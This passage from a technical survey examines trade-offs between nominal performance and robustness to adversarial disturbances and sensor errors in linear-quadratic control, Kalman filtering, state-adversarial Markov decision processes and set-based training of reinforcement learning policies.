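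To minimise the adversarial cost, Lee and colleagues first replace the adversary's energy limit with a price: the adversary pays $\mu$ for each unit of squared disturbance. Then they work backwards from the last step. At each step the future cost is a quadratic function of the state, $x^\top P x$, plus a constant. The adversary's best move is to push the state further in the direction in which it was already heading, weighted by $P$, and this replaces $P$ with a larger matrix $M$. The controller then picks the action that minimises the total. Over a long horizon the matrices settle at a solution of

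$$M = P + P(\mu I - P)^{-1}P$$

$$P = Q + A^\top M A - A^\top M B\,(R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A$$

and the controller is $u = -(R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A\,x$. The second equation is a Riccati equation, which standard software solves quickly. As $\mu$ grows, disturbances become too expensive for the adversary, $M$ approaches $P$, and the controller becomes the ordinary LQR. If $\mu$ is too small, no solution exists, because the adversary can profit without limit. For a fixed energy limit, a search over $\mu$ finds the price at which the adversary spends exactly that much.

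In the one-variable plant with $\mu = 4$, these equations raise the gain from 0.46 to 0.55 when $a = 0.8$, and from 0.79 to 1.00 when $a = 1.2$. The nominal cost rises by 1.6 per cent in the stable plant and 6.4 per cent in the unstable one, while the reachable radius under pushes of a fixed size shrinks by 12 and 25 per cent respectively.

Designing against the adversary in this theory makes the controller more sensitive to its readings, because the adversary disturbs the state and the best defence is a quick response. The higher gain increases the reachable radius under sensor errors from 0.70 $\epsilon$ to 0.73 $\epsilon$ in the stable plant, but decreases it from 1.34 $\epsilon$ to 1.25 $\epsilon$ in the unstable plant. A controller that is robust to state disturbances, such as gusts of wind, may therefore be more or less robust to sensor errors, depending on whether the plant is stable.

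### Which systems lose the most

The extra nominal cost of any stabilising linear controller has an exact formula. At each state the system visits under the new controller, let $\Delta u$ be the difference between its action and the one the ordinary LQR would choose. The extra cost is the long-run average of

$$\Delta u^\top H\,\Delta u, \qquad H = R + B^\top P_\star B$$

where $P_\star$ is the Riccati solution without an adversary. The cost depends on the square of the change in gain, so a small amount of robustness is nearly free. Raising the price $\mu$ from 4 to 40 in the unstable plant cuts the extra cost from 6.4 to 0.05 per cent.

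Lee and colleagues use this formula to bound the extra cost from both sides. For sufficiently large $\mu$, and leaving the system's other properties in the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2\,\eta^2}{\mu^2} \;\le\; \text{extra nominal cost} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2\,\nu}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The number $\nu$ measures controllability, meaning how far the controller can move the state in the hardest direction with a fixed amount of effort. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, $\sum_t A^t B B^\top (A^\top)^t$. The number $\eta$ measures how far disturbances can move the state in the easiest direction while the ordinary LQR is running.

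Robustness sacrifices little performance when the controller can easily move every part of the state, but a lot when disturbances can strongly excite some part of the state despite the ordinary controller. The upper bound on this loss also grows as controllability gets worse, but the actual loss may be far below the bound, so poorly controllable systems don't necessarily lose more. For example, if a stable plant has an actuator so weak that it barely affects the state, the ordinary and robust controllers both leave the plant mostly alone and perform almost equally well.

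Lee and colleagues found evidence that poor controllability can worsen the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance. They simulated a system with a position and a velocity, in which the controller sets the change in velocity and a parameter $\rho$ sets how much the velocity changes the position at each step. At small $\rho$ the controller has little influence on the position, which is a serious problem because the system does not return to its target without control. They designed controllers for a range of adversary budgets and plotted nominal against adversarial cost. As $\rho$ fell, the curves moved upward and became wider, so robust controllers gave up more nominal performance.

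The results are more favourable in an aircraft example from an earlier paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed. Under purely random noise, the $H_2$ controller did best because it is optimal for that case, but the adversarially robust controller was close behind. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller beat the other three. It also did best against the worst-case adversary, as expected, because it was the only controller designed for exactly that adversary and budget.

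### When the controller has to estimate the state

So far the sensor has measured the whole state. Often it measures only part of it, such as position but not speed, and the controller needs an estimator for the rest. The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model and corrects the prediction using each new measurement. Under the usual assumptions about noise, it has the smallest average squared error of any linear filter. An LQR that acts on Kalman estimates is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

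LQR controllers with exact measurements tolerate fairly large errors in the model. LQG controllers may tolerate almost none, as John Doyle showed in 1978 with a small unstable system. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used Doyle's example to test whether reinforcement learning has the same problem. The optimal LQG controller became unstable if the plant responded 0.07 per cent more strongly than expected. With one sensor and one actuator, a sensor that reads 0.07 per cent too high has the same effect on stability. They searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the reward, from 30,000 random starting points. The best policy performed about 8 per cent worse than the optimum and still became unstable at an error of 1.1 per cent.

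Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied each action by a random factor during training. As they widened the factor's range, up to 40 per cent either way, the policies tolerated larger errors and their nominal cost rose. Increasing the process noise during training did not improve robustness. In Doyle's example, more process noise makes the optimal controller even more fragile, because the noise enters from outside and does not change how the plant responds to the controller.

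Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that a related conflict exists in the estimator alone. They had in mind a vehicle that finds its position with a camera. A learned perception map converts each image into a measurement, and the designer estimates the size of its errors from training images. In rain, the errors may be much larger. The setup is

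$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t$$

where $y_t$ is the measurement and $v_t$ its noise, with covariance $R_v$. A linear filter corrects its prediction by a gain $L$ times the difference between the actual and predicted measurement. Accuracy means a low long-run average squared error. Robustness means a low sensitivity, defined as the rate at which that error grows with the measurement noise:

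$$\text{sensitivity}(L) = \text{Tr}\left[\frac{d\,\text{error}(L)}{dR_v}\right]$$

By the theorem, the lowest sensitivity possible for a given permitted error strictly decreases as that error rises from that of the Kalman filter to that of a filter with a gain of zero, which ignores the measurements. So among the filters that achieve this lowest sensitivity, greater robustness always comes with lower accuracy, and the Kalman filter is the most sensitive.

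A filter for the stable plant above, with $a = 0.8$, unit process noise and no control, shows why. The sensor measures $x$ with noise of variance $q$, and the designer assumes $q = 1$. The Kalman filter designed for that value has a gain of 0.58 and an error of $0.20 + 0.38q$. A filter with a gain of 0.3 has an error of $0.71 + 0.13q$. If $q$ is 1, the Kalman filter has the smaller error, 0.58 compared with 0.84. If $q$ is more than about 2.1, the filter with the lower gain has the smaller error, because less of the sensor noise gets into its estimate.

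The proof assumes that the dynamics are linear and known, that the noise is Gaussian and independent over time, that the filter's gain is constant, and that the state settles down without control. Al Makdah and colleagues extend the result to most unstable systems, though not to those on the border between stable and unstable. More importantly, the theorem covers only robustness to a change in the overall noise level, averaged over all the errors that might result, rather than to the worst single error within a perturbation radius. It also applies only to estimation. For the complete loop of estimator and controller, they found a similar trade-off numerically but did not prove it.

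Their vehicle simulations mostly agree with the theory. When the variance of the measurement noise was 25 times what the designer had assumed, a robust filter followed the path better than the Kalman filter, but it did worse under the assumed noise. They also used realistic camera errors from a driving simulator, in clear weather and rain, and found that the most accurate of six estimators was the most sensitive. That last result is less convincing because they measured sensitivity as a relative increase in error, which tends to make accurate estimators look sensitive.

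Worst-case errors lead to a similar trade-off in estimation. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, derived the exact worst perturbation for a Kalman filter, which is rarely possible in machine learning. They also tied the trade-off to observability, meaning how clearly the measurements reveal each part of the state. Lee and colleagues later bounded the extra error of a robust filter, and the bound grows as observability gets worse. In a one-variable test, the true extra error grew as the measurement became less informative. Their lower bound followed it closely, but their upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude, so these formulas are better for comparing systems than for predicting the size of the extra error.

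Poor controllability and poor observability also compounded each other when Lee and colleagues simulated controllers with partial measurements. These simulations are the closest to the problem of a learned controller with a bad sensor, because the adversary could disturb the measurements as well as the state. Lee and colleagues have no bounds on how much performance is lost to robustness in this case. They can compute the controller only with an iterative method that works well in practice but has no proof of convergence.

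### When robustness lowers the cost

These calculations all assume that the designer's model is correct. Lee and colleagues also tested controllers on a simulated cart that balances a pole, using a camera that tracks one point on the pole. They designed the controllers for a linear approximation of the physics, then ran them on the full nonlinear equations with a little random noise and no adversary. The robust controller had a clearly lower cost than the LQG controller at all three camera positions. Its advantage grew as the tracked point moved down the pole, which makes the state harder to observe. A mixed $H_2/H_\infty$ controller did about as well. The LQG controller was optimal only for the linear approximation, and the difference between the approximation and the full physics was enough to make it worse.

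A designer can also be wrong about the noise. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a designer who knows the dynamics but has only a limited number of noise samples. The controller minimises the worst average cost over all noise distributions within a distance $\rho_W$ of the samples, where distance means how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. They compare it with an ideal controller designed for the true distribution. If $\rho_W$ is large enough for the true distribution to lie within that distance, then

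$$\text{cost} \;\le\; \text{ideal cost} \times \left(1 + \frac{2\rho_W(2s + \rho_W)}{m^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the largest standard deviation of the samples in any direction and $m$ is the smallest true one. With both equal to 1, a distance of 0.01 adds at most 4 per cent to the cost and a distance of 0.1 at most 42 per cent. The bound grows linearly at first and then quadratically.

They checked this on a small unstable system with between 50 and 50,000 samples. With only 50 or 100, a little robustness reduced the true cost by keeping the controller from overfitting the samples. Beyond a certain distance, the cost rose again. With larger samples, the estimated distribution was already close to the true one, and any increase in the distance raised the cost.

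## Can one policy be both optimal and robust?

In the linear plants above, the gain with the lowest nominal cost never gave the smallest reachable set. In other decision processes the conflict can be sharper, because the policy that does best under attack from one starting state may do badly from another. We can study this precisely in the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), where an adversary chooses what the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues write $B(s)$ for the set of observations the adversary may show in true state $s$, and $\nu(s)$ for the one it picks, which is always the same for a given state. The policy then draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$.

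An optimal robust policy must have a worst-case return at least as high as any other policy's, from every starting state. Without an adversary, a decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every state, but with an adversary, an optimal robust policy may not exist.

### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues prove this with three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, arranged in a circle. The policy can stay or move to the next state. Moving earns 1 in $S_1$, staying earns 1 in $S_2$ and $S_3$, and the other choices earn nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The adversary may show the policy any of the three states at any time.

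With exact observations, the best policy moves out of $S_1$ and then stays in $S_2$ forever, earning 100 from every starting state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, so the policy stays, and shows $S_1$ in the other two states, so the policy moves on. A policy that flips a coin at every step earns 50, with or without the adversary.

| Policy | Worst case from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
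|---|---|---|---|
| Best with exact observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the eight deterministic policies, six use both actions, and the adversary can reduce all six to zero by triggering the wrong action every time. The other two ignore the observation, and each does worse than the coin from at least one state. So a robust policy may need to be random, which is never necessary in an ordinary decision process.

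Randomness doesn't solve the whole problem, because no policy is best from all three states. A policy that is best from $S_2$ must earn 100 there, so it must stay at every step. Since the adversary can show it $S_1$ instead, it must also stay whenever it observes $S_1$. But then it earns nothing when it really starts in $S_1$, where flipping a coin earns 50.

This is an extreme case, because an adversary that can show the controller anything makes its observations worthless. A height sensor with an error of 10 cm still gives the drone a lot of information. The example shows that no general guarantee exists, but not how often the problem affects real controllers.

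### Finding the worst adversary

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is fairly easy. The adversary faces an ordinary decision process of its own, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues compute the policy's worst-case return by starting from any guess $V$ and repeatedly replacing it with

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

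where $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so at 0.99 about 460 rounds reduce it to 1 per cent of its starting value.

This calculation does not extend to finding the best policy. A policy must assign one set of action probabilities to each observation, even though several true states that need different actions may produce the same observation. A program also cannot go through every state of a robot with continuous measurements. Researchers can instead train a second network as the adversary, but this gives only the return under that adversary's attack.

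### A bound that allows for almost any loss

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much return the worst adversary can take from a policy. The bound uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of actions. If $V_\pi$ is the nominal return and $\tilde V_\pi$ the worst-case return, then

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

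$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The bound is zero for the coin-flipping policy, whose probabilities never change, and that policy indeed loses nothing.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. Returns lie between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes action probabilities by less than about 1 per cent. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its action, the mean can move by at most about a fortieth of the noise's standard deviation. For a deterministic policy, any change of action counts as a distance of 1, so the bound is useless.

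The constant is large because the bound allows for a disastrous mistake at every step. With this discount factor, about 100 future steps matter, and a wrong action at any of them could in principle reduce the return by up to 200 times the largest reward. In most tasks, a wrong action does less damage because the controller can usually recover from it. The bound is a reason to add a robustness penalty to the training loss, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it, but it guarantees very little about the trained policy.

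### If errors never change the best action

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the conflict between optimality and robustness mostly disappears in realistic tasks. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally, with exact observations throughout. They assume that the action maximizing $Q^*$ is the same for a state and every observation within $\epsilon$ of it.

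A longer version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), builds the assumption into the decision process. In its intrinsic state-adversarial process, the adversary may show only observations from $B^*(s)$, the members of $B(s)$ that have the same best action as $s$. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that in this process the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. The optimal policy takes the same action whichever permitted observation it receives, so its worst-case return equals its nominal return. No other policy can have a higher worst-case return, because the adversary may always show the true state, and with exact observations no policy has a higher return than the optimal one.

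The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. The assumption rules out the three-state example, where the adversary works only by showing the agent states whose best action differs from that of the true state. How useful the theorem is depends on how many states violate the assumption in practice.

### Are the exceptions rare?

Li and colleagues prove that every exceptional state lies within $\epsilon$ of a state where either two actions tie for best or $Q^*$ is discontinuous and the best action changes. They consider ties practically absent from complex tasks, and estimate the volume of the exceptional states at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state variables, which is very small when $\epsilon$ is small and $d$ is large.

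However, their proof of the $\epsilon^d$ figure requires $Q^*$ to be continuous and the number of tied states to be finite, which is very restrictive. If $Q^*$ is continuous, the actions "left" and "right" must tie somewhere between a region where "left" is best and one where "right" is best. With two state variables, these ties typically form a line, and with three, a surface. A finite number of points can't separate two regions of a square, so if there are only finitely many ties, a single action is best almost everywhere and the control task is nearly trivial.

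The volume of exceptional states is therefore usually proportional to $\epsilon$, not $\epsilon^d$. In a square of side 1 with $\epsilon = 0.01$, one tied point makes 0.04 per cent of the states exceptional, while a line of ties straight across makes 2 per cent exceptional. A controller may spend much more than 2 per cent of its time near such a line, because it doesn't visit all states equally often. If the drone could only switch its motors fully on or off, it would hold its altitude by switching back and forth, and with short time steps it would spend most of its flight close to the line of ties.

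The assumption is more believable when the observations are images. Li and colleagues give examples from Atari games in which an attack changes the network's action but not the best action. Changing each pixel slightly does not move the ball in Pong, and the altered image hardly ever shows a different position. In contrast, every false reading inside the box is a height and speed that the drone could really have.

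There is a better defence of their conclusion, which doesn't need the exceptions to be rare. Near a tie, the second-best action is almost as good as the best. Suppose $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the state. Acting on a reading that is off by $\epsilon$ then costs at most $2L\epsilon$ per decision, because the values of the right and the wrong action can each be off by $L\epsilon$. Adding this up over all future steps gives

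$$\text{loss under the worst attack} \;\le\; \frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

for the ordinary optimal policy, from every starting state. Where returns change smoothly with the state, a policy can thus be optimal and nearly robust at once.

The bound is weak where $Q^*$ is steep. A vehicle heading straight for an obstacle can pass it on either side, and the choice makes little difference while the obstacle is far away. An adversary that keeps shifting the sensor reading from one side to the other can stop the vehicle from committing to either. Each wrong turn reduces the expected return more than the one before, until the last one causes a crash.

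### The largest error and the average error

If the optimal policy is robust, it is puzzling that ordinary training, which aims for the optimal policy, produces such fragile networks. Li and colleagues blame the way training measures error. Deep Q-learning trains a network $Q$ to estimate $Q^*$ by reducing the Bellman error,

$$\Big|\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\Big|$$

which is the difference between the network's estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Training reduces the average of this error over the states it samples.

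A network's average error can be small even if it makes large errors in narrow regions of the state space. If states lie between 0 and 1, and the network prefers the wrong action only in intervals 0.00001 wide, one every 0.01, it is wrong in 0.1 per cent of states and its nominal return could be excellent. But every state is within $\epsilon = 0.01$ of one of these intervals, so the adversary can cause a mistake anywhere. Li and colleagues construct a decision process in which this can happen however small the average error is.

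Keeping the largest Bellman error small rules out such spikes. If the error is at most $\eta$ everywhere, the network's estimate is always within $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, a bound of $100\,\eta$ at a discount of 0.99. The network can then rank a wrong action highest only in states where the best actions are nearly tied.

No program can compute the largest error over a continuous set of states, so CAR-DQN approximates it. For each sampled state, it searches the box of observations for the one with the largest error. It then gives more weight to the samples with large errors. Because the environment responds only to the true state, the target is the same for the whole box. The loss therefore trains the network to give the same values throughout the box, much as a robustness penalty does.

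Their tests suggest that this search within the box matters more than the focus on the largest error. In the Atari game RoadRunner, an agent trained in the ordinary way on the average error scored 0 under attack. Adding the search while still averaging over the samples raised the score to 36,760, and weighting the worst samples more heavily raised it to 48,230. Using only the worst sample in each batch, which is closest to the theory, gave a score of 24,540. In three simpler games, these choices made little difference.

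### When the action is a continuous quantity

All of this theory assumes a finite list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, so one action can stay best over a whole region of states. But a thrust or a steering angle can take any value, and the best value usually shifts a little whenever the state does.

In the linear plants, the best action is $-kx$. Any error in the reading of $x$ changes this action, so $B^*(x)$ contains only $x$. The theorem still holds, but only because the adversary is no longer allowed to change the reading. The exceptional states here include every state, rather than a rare few.

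The conclusion can also fail outright. In the stable plant with $a = 0.8$, a gain of 0.46 has the lowest nominal cost, 1.37, while a gain of zero has a cost of 2.78 regardless of sensor error. A constant sensor error of $\epsilon$ raises the cost of the 0.46 gain by about $0.51\,\epsilon^2$. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.7, which is large compared with process noise of standard deviation 1, the zero gain has a lower worst-case cost than the nominally optimal gain.

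Li and colleagues left continuous actions to future work in 2024, and their 2025 version only partly addresses them. It proves results like those for $Q$ for policies that output action probabilities. A policy whose probabilities are close to those of a good policy on average may be vulnerable almost everywhere, whereas one that is close in every state is vulnerable only near ties between actions. These theorems assume that the policy takes the most probable action from a finite list. Li and colleagues also apply the idea to simulated robots with continuous actions, in a method called CAR-PPO. It performed well, though on the four-legged Ant its nominal return was 6 to 7 per cent below that of ordinary training. The theorems can't explain these results because they don't cover continuous actions.

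### When the dynamics are uncertain

When the dynamics are uncertain but the observations are exact, a best robust policy often exists. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) uses a model in which a few shared, uncertain factors determine the transition probabilities in all states. In this model, one policy has the best worst-case performance from every starting state, whereas an SA-MDP may have no such policy.

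Robustness may also require little change to the policy. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), when the probabilities in each state could vary separately, the ordinary optimal policy had a worst-case return of 85.46 and the robust policy had one of 86.62. When the probabilities depended on shared factors, both policies had a worst-case return of 90.04.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that several policies can share the best worst-case return but earn different returns when the dynamics are less adversarial. Their algorithm picks, from these policies, one that also does as well as possible under less adversarial dynamics, with little extra computation. This avoids the part of the nominal loss that comes from picking a worse policy among those tied, without lowering the worst-case return.

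Beyond such ties, a designer has to choose between nominal and worst-case return. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, work out every efficient compromise, meaning every policy for which neither return can rise without the other falling. They maximise

$$\lambda \times \text{nominal return} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{worst-case return}$$

for every weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If only the rewards are uncertain, and independently in each state, a variant of linear programming finds the whole curve in one run. One of their examples concerns when to replace an ageing machine with uncertain running costs. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst case of 29.28. At the other end of the curve, the costs are 18.76 and 25.68, so a nominal cost 12 per cent higher buys a worst case 12 per cent lower.

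Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem much harder, because the best compromise can depend on how the system reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the system first moves to state A or B with equal probability. From A, the nominal model leads to a reward of 10, but the worst-case model leads to state C. From B, both models lead to C. In C, the policy can take a safe reward of 5 or a gamble that yields 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

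With equal weights, a policy that reaches C through A should play safe. That path never occurs under the nominal model, so only the worst case counts, and playing safe gives 5 there while gambling gives 4. A policy that reaches C through B should gamble, because its nominal and worst-case returns add up to $8 + 4$, compared with $5 + 5$ for playing safe. Following both rules gives a nominal return of 9 and a worst case of 4.5, for a total of 13.5. Always gambling gives 13, and always playing safe gives 12.5. The best policy therefore depends on the history as well as the current state, and the number of possible histories grows so fast that Xu and Mannor consider the general problem intractable.

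### Memory and a known starting point

Memory can help against sensor errors too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target and several traps. They used no neural network, so approximation errors played no part. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell repeatedly sent this policy into a trap. A policy that also used past observations coped with the same adversary. But they computed that policy for this particular adversary, so a different one might still defeat it.

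The problem also becomes easier if the designer knows where the system is likely to start. The policy then needs the best worst-case return on average over those starting states, rather than from every state separately. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof covers games with several controllers, including the simplest case of a single controller.

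In the three-state example, the best policy can be determined once the starting state is known. From $S_2$ or $S_3$, the policy should always stay. From $S_1$, the best policy without memory stays with a probability of about 90 per cent at each step and earns about 61. A policy that can count steps can instead move on once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 under any attack because it never uses the observations.

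Real systems have to use their observations, but they can check them against one another. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent keeps a set of all the states it could be in. After each action, it works out every state it could have reached and discards those more than $\epsilon$ from the new observation. It then picks the action with the highest worst-case value over the remaining states.

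Suppose a cart moves forward exactly 0.3 m per step and its position sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m. A reading of 1.00 m puts the cart between 0.90 and 1.10 m, and so between 1.20 and 1.40 m after one step. If the next reading is 1.45 m, the cart must be at 1.35 m or beyond, which narrows the range from 0.20 m to 0.05 m. But if the sensor always reads exactly 0.1 m too high, the readings increase by 0.3 m per step, just as the cart's position does, and the range never narrows.

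## How is a policy trained on whole sets of inputs, and what does it cost?

Sun and Zheng's agent keeps a set of possible states while it acts, whereas set-based training uses sets only while the network is learning, to keep the action set small. The finished policy is an ordinary network that turns one measurement into one action, so it needs no extra computing in flight. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) developed the method for image classifiers in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, and Wendl and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning.

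### How a box passes through a network

Both methods describe sets of inputs and outputs as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_q$, called generators:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{q} \beta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

Each generator stands for one source of error, and $\beta_i$ for its unknown size and sign. For the drone with a perturbation radius of 0.1, the centre is the true height and speed, and the two generators are $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$.

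A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns the centre into $Wc + b$ and each generator into $W g_i$, and the result is exact. The hand-written drone policy $a = -0.019 - 0.5z - 0.3\dot z$ is such a layer. It turns the two generators into −0.05 and −0.03, so the action can be up to 0.08 from the centre, as before. Errors that two units share also cancel correctly, because they belong to the same generator.

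The difficulty comes at the ReLU units, because a zonotope has straight edges and a ReLU has a bend at zero. If a unit's input $x$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the program replaces the bend with a straight line and an allowance for error:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \in m x + t \pm d, \qquad m = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad t = d = \frac{-u\,l}{2(u-l)}$$

If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, the slope is $3/4 = 0.75$, and the offset and the error are both $3/8 = 0.375$. The line is 0.375 too low at either end of the range and 0.375 too high at zero. With the error included, the enclosure runs from −0.75 to 3, while the true output runs from 0 to 3.

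A plain interval would give exactly 0 to 3 for this neuron. The zonotope includes impossible negative values because it tracks how the output depends on the input, which usually gives tighter bounds in the next layer. Suppose the next layer subtracts the neuron's input from its output. The true result is between 0 and 1. Intervals give −3 to 4, because they combine the lowest output with the highest input and the highest output with the lowest input. The zonotope gives $-0.25x + 0.375 \pm 0.375$, which runs from −0.75 to 1.

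The error of 0.375 becomes a new generator, so the list of generators grows as the set passes through the network. A neuron whose input stays on one side of zero adds no error. The enclosure of a whole network is therefore tight when few neurons have inputs that can change sign within the box.

### One training step

Wendl and colleagues published the final version of the algorithm in 2026. It builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method of the kind that trains the drone. At each step of a flight, the program forms the box of possible measurements around the true state and passes it through the actor, which gives an enclosure of the action set. The program shifts this set by random exploration noise and executes the action at the centre. The simulator returns a reward and the next state, and the program stores the state, action set, reward and next state in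 a buffer.

The centre of the enclosure differs slightly from the action the actor would choose for the true state. In the neuron above, the centre of the input is 1 and ReLU(1) is 1, but the centre of the enclosure is 1.125. Wendl and colleagues prove that the centre after a ReLU equals the neuron's average output when its input is spread evenly over its range. So the drone executes roughly the average action over the box during training, but the actor's output for a single reading afterwards. These actions differ little when few neurons can switch.

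The program then updates both networks on a batch of 64 stored steps. For the critic, it passes the set of states and actions through the network and gets an enclosure $\mathcal{Q}$ of the predicted returns, with centre $c_\mathcal{Q}$ and width $\text{dia}(\mathcal{Q})$. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_\mathcal{Q} - y)^2 + \frac{\eta_Q}{\epsilon}\, \ln \text{dia}(\mathcal{Q})$$

where $y$ is the critic's usual target. The first term makes the prediction accurate at the centre and the second makes it vary less across the box. The actor's update increases

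$$c_\mathcal{Q} - \frac{\eta_\mu}{\epsilon}\Big[\,\omega \sum_j \ln \text{dia}(\mathcal{A}_j) + (1-\omega)\, \ln \text{dia}(\mathcal{Q})\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_j$ is the range of the $j$-th component of the action. The first term is the aim of ordinary training, a high predicted return for the executed action. The rest is the robustness penalty. The weight $\eta_\mu$ sets its strength, and $\omega$ divides it between the width of the action set and the width of the predicted returns.

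Ordinary training computes one gradient, for one output. Here the gradient is itself a zonotope, with a centre $c'$ and generators $G'$, so each action in the set has its own gradient, and the penalty moves actions at the edge toward the centre. For a linear layer whose input has centre $c$ and generators $G$, the gradient for the weights is

$$c'\,c^\top + G'\,G^\top$$

The first product is the ordinary gradient. The second can shrink a weight because that weight passes on sensor error, even if the action at the centre is already the best one.

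### A penalty with no floor

Because the penalty uses the logarithm of the action set's width, halving the width lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the width was 1 or 0.01. Wendl and colleagues derive the logarithm by treating each output as uniformly distributed over its interval, which gives a probability density of one over the width, and then taking the negative logarithm, the standard way to turn probabilities into losses. Koller and colleagues instead penalise the size of the set itself, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared generator entries.

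The logarithm falls without limit as the width approaches zero, so a policy that ignores its sensor has an infinitely good score, whatever its return. Training can only succeed by settling at a local optimum before it reaches such a policy.

For the stable linear plant with $a = 0.8$, the action set has a width of $2k\epsilon$, so the penalty amounts to adding $\lambda \ln k$ to the nominal cost, for some weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the gain $k$ settles at 0.42 instead of 0.46, and the nominal cost rises by only 0.4 per cent. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the gain settles at 0.32 and the cost rises by 4 per cent. When $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.52, there is no local optimum, so the gain falls to zero and the cost doubles. Wendl and colleagues found something similar on the drone, where moderate values of $\eta_\mu$ gave stable training and very large ones slowed it or prevented it from reaching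 a good policy. A similar collapse in the gain may be one reason that very large values caused problems.

Dividing by $\epsilon$ is also less natural here than in the method for classifiers. The size of a set grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the division lets Koller and colleagues keep the same penalty weight at different radii. But the penalty here uses the logarithm of the width. If a policy is close to linear within the box, doubling $\epsilon$ adds only a constant to that logarithm, and the division then halves the penalty's effect on the policy's weights. A designer who trains for a larger sensor error without raising $\eta_\mu$ could end up with a weaker penalty. This does not affect the published comparisons, because Wendl and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.1 throughout.

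Neither loss includes the worst-case return. The program collects its experience with exact measurements, the critic's target estimates the nominal return, and the penalty covers only a single pass through the network. The penalty is a proxy for the robust objective, and not always a good one, because in an unstable plant a narrower action set can lead to a larger reachable set. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a robust policy and that a verifier still has to check the trained policy.

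### Penalising actions or predicted returns

With $\omega = 1$, the penalty applies only to the action set, so the critic does not have to use sets. Wendl and colleagues call this version SA-PC (set-based actor, point-based critic). In SA-SC, the critic is set-based too, and the penalty also covers the width of its predictions.

The argument for SA-SC is that some changes of action matter more than others. If one of a vehicle's controls strongly affects its return and another hardly does, SA-PC penalises variation in both, while SA-SC can concentrate on the first.

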